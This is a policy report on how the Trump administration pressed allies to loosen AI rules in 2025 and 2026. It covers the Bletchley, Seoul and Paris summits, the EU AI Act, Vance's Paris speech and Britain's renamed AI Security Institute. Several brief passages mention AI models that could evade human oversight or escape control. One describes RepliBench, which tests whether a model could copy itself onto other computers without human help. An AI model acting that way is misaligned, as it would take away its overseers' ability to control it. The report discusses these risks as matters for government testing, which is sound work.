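# United States pressure on allies' AI regulation and safety agendas in 2025 and 2026

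## AI safety rules and American leverage at the start of 2025

From February 2025, US President Donald Trump's administration urged the European Union (EU) and its member states, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia to loosen their regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and online services. It applied pressure through tariff threats, trade deals, visa bans and refusals to sign joint statements. Over the next two years, some of these allies dropped or postponed AI safety measures, some kept their existing ones, and in 2026 several moved back towards binding rules. It is unclear how much US pressure caused these changes, since many also had domestic support.

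When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, most of the allies' AI safety commitments were voluntary. The EU had a general law on AI in force, and South Korea's parliament had passed one in December 2024 that would take effect in 2026. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia had no such law and relied on summit declarations, company promises and, except in Australia, a small public institute that studied or tested AI models.

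### The summits and the first institutes

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories accepted that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration created no legal duties, but the signatories promised to build a shared body of evidence and develop risk-based policies at home, while recognising that national approaches might differ.

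A smaller group met on the second day, without China. According to the UK government's statement of the results, *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and several leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their own countries, and they planned to share the results with other countries when they could do so safely. Most frontier developers were American, so the other governments would depend a good deal on Washington's cooperation.

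The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more specific promises. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. The signatories included the United States, the EU and the other five allies. They supported the creation of safety institutes. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), also published by the UK government, they set out an ambition to link these institutes in an international network.

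Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, also made commitments, which the UK government, as host, announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and define the point at which a risk became intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) gives the examples of a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. China attended but is not listed as a signatory. The companies' frameworks and the ministers' proposals were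 both due by the next summit, in France, which opened three weeks after Trump's inauguration.

Governments set up AI safety institutes alongside these meetings. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November. The US Department of Commerce announced an American institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the three together as technical government bodies that focus on evaluating advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. But Britain had put about £100 million and dozens of researchers into its institute, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

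The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the new institute would run evaluations, do research and pass on information, with companies sharing theirs voluntarily. It would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its broad remit covered both safety and security, and the planned evaluations extended from weapons and cybercrime to biased outputs, effects on democracy and the loss of human control over AI systems.

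The EU gave the work to a regulator. Its AI Office, which opened in early 2024, has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute would, but as Araujo and colleagues point out, its mandate is much broader and stronger because it also enforces the AI Act. A safety mandate can be a legal duty on AI developers or a task that a government assigns to a public body, and the difference matters when counting what the allies later gave up. Ministers can change such a task by announcement, whereas changing an EU law takes a European Commission proposal and the agreement of the member states and the European Parliament.

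### The EU's AI Act as first adopted

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties increase with the risk, as the European Commission's question-and-answer guide *Scope and objectives* explains.

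A few uses are illegal, including social scoring, subliminal manipulation, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build databases of faces, and reading emotions at work or in school except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as a search for an abducted person.

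The Act allows high-risk systems but places most of its requirements on them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if it serves one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, marking exams or assessing asylum claims. Before selling the system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements, which include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records and allowing for human oversight.

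General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have separate rules. Every provider must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), although the Commission can add models below that line and exempt models above it. The dangers the Commission lists are close to those discussed at Bletchley: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks and escape from human control. A delay to the high-risk rules therefore does not change the Act's main provisions on frontier AI.

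The law was to apply in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* as it stood before the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026 that postponed the high-risk rules.

| Original date | Rules due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, definitions and a duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; supervisory bodies in place |
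| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring; start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

*Chapter XII* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the largest fines for banned uses, at up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 percent, again whichever is higher. The same limits apply to most other breaches. Under Article 99, the fine for giving the authorities false information is up to €7.5 million or 1 percent, although the European Commission gives the percentage as 1.5 in its explanation. Small firms face the lower of the two amounts in each case.

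The Act annoyed Americans partly because it ties fines to worldwide turnover. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that this punishes large, diversified US firms for revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. A maximum fine of 7 percent would be nearly $20 billion, more than the company's projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. But that rate is for practices like social scoring. The more likely risk for such a company is breaking the rules on general-purpose models, for which the maximum would be about $8.5 billion. Nagrath's argument about who bears the burden is stronger, since seven of the twelve developers that had probably trained a model above the 10^25 threshold were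 American and one was European.

### Digital rules that are not AI safety rules

American officials often complained about European "tech regulation" in general, and much of their criticism was aimed at laws other than the AI Act. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance singled out the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection regulation, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025).

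The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content and to explain their decisions to remove posts. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, for instance to elections or children, and can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is closer to competition law. It applies to a handful of very large "gatekeepers", most of them American, and forbids practices such as ranking their own products above a rival's. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches.

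A digital services tax is a national levy on the revenue that large online firms earn from activities such as advertising and running marketplaces. At the start of 2025 Britain charged 2 percent, and France and Canada charged 3 percent. Governments introduced these taxes because online firms can earn large sums in a country while declaring little taxable profit there. Washington objects that the revenue thresholds mean the taxes apply mainly to American companies.

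None of these measures requires anyone to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities. If Canada abolished its tax or the EU stopped enforcing the DMA, every AI safety measure would remain in place. The DSA overlaps somewhat with AI safety rules, since a large platform that builds a chatbot into its service may have to include it in its risk assessment. Still, a concession on taxes or content moderation is not evidence that an ally weakened its AI safety rules. An ally might even give up a tax to protect a law it cares about more. American negotiators tended to group all of these measures as non-tariff barriers, meaning rules other than customs duties that a trading partner says obstruct its exports. It is therefore necessary to check which rule each threat was about.

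### What changed in Washington

Under President Joe Biden, the United States had helped organise the safety agenda. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies training the largest models to report the training and their safety test results to the government. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) presented the American institute as a way of carrying out the department's tasks under the order.

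Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. On 23 January he signed its replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The new order did not close the American institute and contained no requests to other governments.

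In his "America First" trade memorandum of 20 January, Trump ordered an investigation into whether other countries were imposing discriminatory taxes on American companies. The dispute over digital taxes was therefore under way before the administration had said anything to its allies about AI safety.

### The means of pressure

Tariffs were the least targeted form of American leverage, because the taxed goods need have no connection with the dispute. Washington can threaten tariffs on a country's cars over its rules for search engines. American importers pay the duty, but the exporting country loses sales when its goods become more expensive. Allies' exposure varies widely. Canada sent roughly three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, a far higher share than any other ally on the list.

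Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 provides a more formal route. It lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and, if the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, respond with tariffs or other restrictions. The procedure takes months, which gives the other government time to bargain. During Trump's first term, the Trade Representative used Section 301 to investigate France's digital services tax and in July 2020 announced duties of 25 percent on about $1.3 billion of French goods. The Trade Representative suspended the duties in January 2021, and France kept its tax.

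Trade deals can turn such a threat into a lasting commitment. A partner accepts a clause, such as a promise not to discriminate against American digital firms, in return for a lower tariff. If it later passes a law that Washington regards as a breach, it risks losing the lower tariff, so the clause can discourage rules that nobody has drafted yet.

Visa bans target individuals. US immigration law lets the secretary of state refuse entry to a foreigner whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for American foreign policy. Banning an official or campaigner does not change foreign law, but it may make others in similar jobs more cautious.

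The United States loses very little by refusing to sign a joint text. Its refusal leaves the text without the support of the country where most frontier developers are based, and other governments may soften the wording in advance to avoid that. They can also sign without the United States, as 61 countries and regional blocs did in Paris.

The last source of leverage is the technology itself. American companies design most of the advanced chips used to train AI, and the government can require a licence to export them. In its final week, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and extended export controls to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Several EU members were not in the top tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but allies still depended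 on American technology. According to Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, and Nagrath reports that American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

An ally that changed course after an American threat may have done so for other reasons. The strongest evidence of American influence is a statement by one of the ally's own officials that the government acted because of American pressure. Officials' accounts can still mislead, because a minister may blame the Americans for an unpopular retreat or be embarrassed to admit giving way to them. Press reports based on unnamed sources are weaker, since readers cannot judge who was speaking or why, but they are often the only account of a private negotiation. When timing is the only evidence,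 American influence is possible but not established.

If a government made its decision before the pressure began, that counts against American influence. For example, France had already recast the AI Safety Summit, which it was to host in Paris, as an "AI Action Summit" in 2024. Araujo and colleagues noted France's preference for innovation that October, before Trump won the election. His administration may have affected the summit's outcome, but he cannot have caused that earlier shift.

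The case for American influence is also weaker if other causes would have been enough to produce the change. The EU had strong reasons of its own to loosen its digital rules. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on EU competitiveness that inconsistent and restrictive regulation was holding back the EU's economy. Csernatoni also describes how technology companies and member states successfully lobbied for a more flexible AI Act during its negotiation, and how France led a group of governments that obtained the national security exemption.

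Some of those companies were American, which makes the test harder to apply. Lobbying by Google or Meta in Brussels is not US government pressure, and it also happened under Biden, but after January 2025 the companies and the White House often asked for the same thing. Pressure can also affect how quickly or how far a government makes a change it already wanted. In such cases it is fair to conclude that Washington contributed, but the size of its contribution should be left open unless someone involved has described it.

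## The Paris summit of February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to CSIS, whereas Britain had limited the Bletchley meeting to 100. Macron wanted to attract investment and spoke mostly about the opportunities of AI. Vance represented the United States and used his first speech abroad as vice president to explain what the new administration wanted from other governments. The EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

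### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second morning. He began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

He then set out four priorities. The administration would keep American AI technology the global "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' preferred partner in adopting AI. It would encourage "pro-growth" policies, because excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would keep AI free from ideological bias and prevent anyone from turning American AI into a tool for censorship. It would also follow a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI makes workers more productive rather than replacing them. Vance offered to work with every country in the room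 but promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips, so for most allies partnership would mean buying American technology.

He mentioned AI safety mainly to argue that governments had given it too much attention. He said countries would not win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He did not discuss the dangers that had led governments to start the summits. The threats he described came from hostile states that use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He closed with a story about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty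 and prosperity in the right hands", and suggested that leaders think about AI the same way.

Vance also warned against buying technology from authoritarian governments, which he said had subsidised and exported cheap security cameras and 5G equipment. A country that bought such technology, he said, was chaining itself to a master that wanted to "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to work with allies to keep advanced AI from adversaries. He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to mean it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful free model the month before, and the share price of the American chip designer Nvidia had fallen 17 percent. Vance was asking allies to go easier on American technology companies and to avoid their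 main foreign competitors.

He invited other governments to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". He wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he asked "our European friends, in particular" to approach the technology with optimism. He was much firmer about American companies. He said the administration had heard that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on them, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He did not threaten tariffs or any other specific penalty.

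Vance named two foreign laws, both from the EU. He complained that the Digital Services Act made American companies remove content and police "so-called misinformation". He also criticised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for imposing endless compliance costs on smaller firms, some of which had responded by blocking European users. He never mentioned the AI Act, although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought that his remark about tightening the screws probably referred to two laws on online content, the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

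Vance's general attack on "excessive regulation of the AI sector" obviously applied to the EU's AI Act, but he did not ask the EU to repeal, delay or amend any part of it. His specific complaints were about content moderation and privacy.

### The case against regulating early

Vance argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and "unfairly benefit incumbents", the companies that already dominate the market. He said these companies were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or only the incumbent that requested it.

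Officials who regulate a technology early must guess which uses will be harmful and which valuable. If they ban or burden a valuable one, few people will notice, because nobody can point to a product that a company decided not to build. Much of the cost of compliance is also fixed, because a firm needs lawyers and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can afford this more easily than a start-up, so it may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its future competitors more. A leading AI company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the public needs protection.

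Vance's supporters welcomed both the argument and the change of subject. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government should restrict a technology until someone shows it to be safe. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new things without prior approval. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), in the conservative news site the Daily Signal, emphasised the connection with free speech, arguing that too much risk aversion stifles innovation and encourages ideological censorship.

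Vance offered little evidence. Besides the GDPR, he cited a forecast that more than half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States, which he credited to America's open regulatory environment. Light regulation may well have helped, but so did America's capital markets, universities and existing technology companies, and a forecast of total investment cannot separate these causes.

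Vance's point about incumbents fits some European rules better than others. A small firm that sells software for sorting job applications may find the AI Act's high-risk requirements hard to afford. But few start-ups can afford to train a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the duties most relevant to frontier AI fall mainly on incumbents. Most of the incumbents in Europe are American, so a government that followed Vance's advice to leave American technology companies alone would be protecting the firms he had told it to distrust.

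### Objections at the summit

Safety researchers criticised the summit as a whole more than they criticised Vance. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The critics complained that frontier models had become much more capable since Bletchley, which increased both the risks and the need for safeguards, while the leaders in Paris preferred to talk about accelerating progress. On 29 January the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the first *International AI Safety Report*, with more than a hundred contributors. He spent the summit at side events discussing the risks of frontier AI.

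Vance's suspicion of incumbents is a reason to treat Amodei's view with some caution, since Anthropic sells frontier models. It does not apply to Bengio, an academic, or to the Future of Life Institute. To answer them, Vance needed to argue either that severe harm from AI is unlikely or distant, or that governments could still act in time once the danger became clearer, but he argued neither. The researchers had not shown that any particular rule would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost.

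Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on the ethics and regulation of AI at Oxford, took a third position. They welcomed the declaration's move away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of Bletchley, which focused on existential threats, and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They also agreed with Vance that large companies may want regulation as a barrier against newcomers. But they argued that a government that believed this should also enforce competition law vigorously and ask whether a few companies ought to dominate AI at all. Vance had once called for the break-up of Google and had praised Lina Khan, the previous chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The Trump administration's new head of the commission was signalling a retreat from her aggressive approach, so they doubted how sincere the argument was. They also pointed out that if America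 may put its own interests first, other countries may do the same, including in how they regulate speech.

European leaders answered that rules help companies because people will not use technology they distrust. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. According to Hallam, Macron argued in his closing address that without regulation, people might reject AI as unreliable. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who did not stay to hear her. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she defended the AI Act by name. She said it gave companies a single set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and that "safety is in the interest of business".

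This is a good answer to the claim that all regulation burdens small firms, because a start-up selling across Europe would find 27 national laws much harder to follow than one. But it holds only if member states would otherwise have passed their own laws. It also does not show that the common rules are the right ones, and von der Leyen admitted in the same passage that they needed to be easier to follow.

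### What the declaration said about safety

The declaration runs to six paragraphs and creates no legal obligations. In the version that Macron's office released on 11 February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories agreed on six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
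- helping innovation and avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The practical measures were modest. Nine countries, including France, Germany and India, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

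Safety appears as one of seven adjectives in the list of priorities, and the signatories mentioned it in similar lists elsewhere. Only the fifth paragraph is mainly about safety, and it is three sentences long, about a tenth of the text. In it the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks by AI, loss of human control or the testing of models before release.

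This was a large step back from Seoul. Ministers there had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals due in Paris, but the Paris declaration does not mention them. Companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks by the summit. Many did, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework at the event; they showed new products instead.

The United States probably did not cause the summit's reduced focus on safety. France had chosen its broader agenda in 2024, and none of the reports about American objections to the text mentions a US request to say less about safety. The administration's general hostility to the subject was already public and may have discouraged anyone who wanted to add more, but no participant has said so.

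### Who signed

News reports gave the number of signatories as 57, 60 or 61, mostly because they counted different things. The list that Macron's office released names 57 countries, though it numbers them to 58 because Estonia appears twice. It also names 15 organisations, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. The office told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported, and at least one did. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia and removes the duplicate Estonia, which makes 58 countries. The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total on that list to 60, which the BBC reported as 60 countries.

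The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS used it for countries and regional blocs together, one more than the Canadian list contains. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* used it for countries alone, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) added the two regional bodies to reach 63. Neither published list contains 61 countries. The best-supported count is 58 countries and two regional bodies.

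All 27 EU member states signed the declaration, as did the EU itself, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and China. Vance's speech came too late to affect the EU countries' decision. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), every national delegation had voted to endorse the declaration by the evening of 6 February, five days before he spoke.

By signing, these allies showed only that they were willing to join a multilateral text without the United States, not that they were resisting Washington on AI safety. The declaration committed its signatories to very little, and it contained so little about frontier AI that a government could sign it and still abandon every safety measure it had planned.

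### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Vance did not discuss the declaration in his speech, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors, wrote that the US government had declined to explain why.

Accounts of what the Americans disliked largely agree. In Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who attended the negotiations says that the language on multilateralism put the Americans off. A newspaper report reproduced on Storyfa adds that the United States had pushed to remove phrases such as "inclusive" and "sustainable for people and the planet". CSIS also mentions objections to the references to diversity and the environment. These accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with Trump's orders, on his first day in office, to withdraw the United States from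 the Paris climate agreement and close federal diversity programmes.

If the Americans did ask for these changes, they did not get them. The declaration's title contained the words "Inclusive and Sustainable" by 7 February and still did when the summit ended. The French and Indian hosts decided that the wording mattered more than an American signature. They gave up little, since the text was not binding and a source close to the organisers, quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, had expected the United States to stay out.

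### The British refusal

A government spokesperson explained Britain's decision to the BBC, saying that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington and said "this is about our own national interest".

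The two governments therefore rejected the declaration for nearly opposite reasons, at least on the surface. The Americans apparently thought it contained too much about global governance, while the British complained that it was not clear enough on the subject. Britain's public position was closer to that of the Future of Life Institute, which had also found the declaration vague.

Some evidence supports the British account. The government had organised the Bletchley summit around catastrophic risks and had the best-funded safety institute, so it could reasonably be disappointed by a text that barely mentioned those risks. It also engaged with the summit's other themes. On the same day it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Climate Action lists it among ten countries supporting a new coalition on AI and the environment. Within days it renamed its institute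 the AI Security Institute, which fits the emphasis on national security.

Britain's explanation that the declaration lacked substance is incomplete, because a government that finds a declaration too weak can usually sign it and ask for more. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was difficult to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. British sources also gave the press different reasons. In the report reproduced by Unique Tokens, one person close to the government described the wording as "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it lacked substance. Another said the declaration contained specific language that Britain had been unable to change, according to PYMNTS.

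There were also reasons to suspect American influence. The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025) mentions earlier reports that Britain would stay out after the United States raised concerns about the wording. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports, and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the decision reflected both strategic alignment with the United States and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

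It is unclear whether American influence led Britain to refuse to sign the declaration. The only on-the-record statement is the British government's denial, which it would probably have issued either way. The reports of American influence rely on unnamed sources and on timing. Such influence is plausible, and the American refusal may have made Britain's easier, since Britain would otherwise have been the only major Western government not to sign. Britain gave up no safety mandate by refusing, because the declaration contained none, but refusing hurt its reputation. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI.

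### European promises to cut red tape

Macron promised simpler rules on 10 February, the evening before Vance spoke. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he told investors that Europe was too slow, that "we will simplify", and that France and Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". France had rebuilt the cathedral of Notre-Dame quickly under special procedures after the 2019 fire, and he wanted to take the same approach to data centres and to authorisations for bringing AI products to market. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, also promised to cut red tape and introduce business-friendly policies, according to Digital Watch's *Macron calls for investment and simplified AI rules*.

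Von der Leyen repeated the promise the next day, saying immediately after she defended the AI Act that "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She did not say which rules she would change. Most of her speech was about computing power and investment, including InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, of which €150 billion would come from a separate private initiative. Bortoletto (2025), a reporter for the news site Eunews, thought Brussels "appeared to align with Washington".

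The Commission's interest in simplification predated the Trump administration. Von der Leyen had described a commitment to reduce companies' reporting obligations by at least 25 percent in an earlier video message to an Italian conference on regulation and AI (*Speech by President von der Leyen*). That target applied to regulation in general and did not involve changing the AI Act. Macron's remarks were also about regulation more broadly, and his examples were building permits, clinical trials and market authorisations. Neither leader had publicly proposed to weaken or delay the rules on frontier AI.

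Vance's speech cannot have caused promises that Macron made the day before it, but the administration could have influenced them in other ways. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* reported that pressure for lighter European rules had grown since Trump cancelled Biden's AI policy, because European companies feared falling further behind. That competitive pressure would exist even if no American official ever mentioned European law. Tasioulas and colleagues saw a more deliberate "Trump factor", in which the administration used tariff threats and its refusal to join multilateral efforts to push the EU towards the American model. They cited Macron's comments and the Commission's decision that week to withdraw a proposed AI liability directive. Macron, however, was asking for faster permits and more investment, which French businesses had wanted for years.

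## Britain's renamed institute and postponed AI bill, 2025 to mid-2026

Three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a planned bill on frontier AI to align with the Trump administration. Both moves looked like concessions to Washington, but the institute continued most of its earlier safety work, whereas the bill never reached Parliament. As a result, AI companies still had no legal duty to let the institute test their models when Keir Starmer left office as prime minister in July 2026.

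### The institute's new name

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

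Parts of Kyle's speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, would have reassured an American audience. He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and said that testing was not "a barrier to market access". After citing China's DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly the technology could advance, he told the institute to test models from every country. He also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, the two subjects most likely to annoy an administration that complained of "ideological bias" in AI and of online censorship.

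No one involved has said that Washington asked for these changes. Vance spoke three days before the government announced them. The timing is suggestive, but his speech is an unlikely cause, because a new team, a defence partnership and an agreement with Anthropic, which the government announced the same day, probably took longer than that to arrange. Trump's order of 23 January had already made the administration's views on bias public, and British officials may have taken them into account.

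Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to MPs, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That was broadly true of weapons and cyberattacks, but the government's original plan for the institute in 2023 had also included evaluations of biased outputs and of effects on democracy. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Supporting remedies for bias is different from testing frontier models for it, so the institute did lose part of its safety mandate.

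The renamed institute kept its work on loss of human control. The government's announcement did not list this risk, which may have led some readers to think that the institute had dropped it. In Munich, however, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In his letter to Onwurah, he also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them.

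The institute's publications suggest that he meant it. In April 2025 its researchers released RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without human help. The institute later funded outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. It also continued some work on democracy, and in December 2025 its researchers published an experiment in the journal Science in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots, to find out what made the chatbots persuasive. These examples do not show how the institute divided its staff, so the new work on crime may have taken some people away from other risks.

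The AI Security Institute later reported more than £15 million in grant funding alongside its own research. Grants are only part of its spending, so comparing that figure with Britain's initial £100 million does not show whether total spending rose or fell. The institute still described its work as testing leading systems before release, informing governments and developing ways to make AI safer.

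### What the bill would have required

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In its first King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out ministers' plans for new laws, the Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Edwards and Bond noted at the time in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

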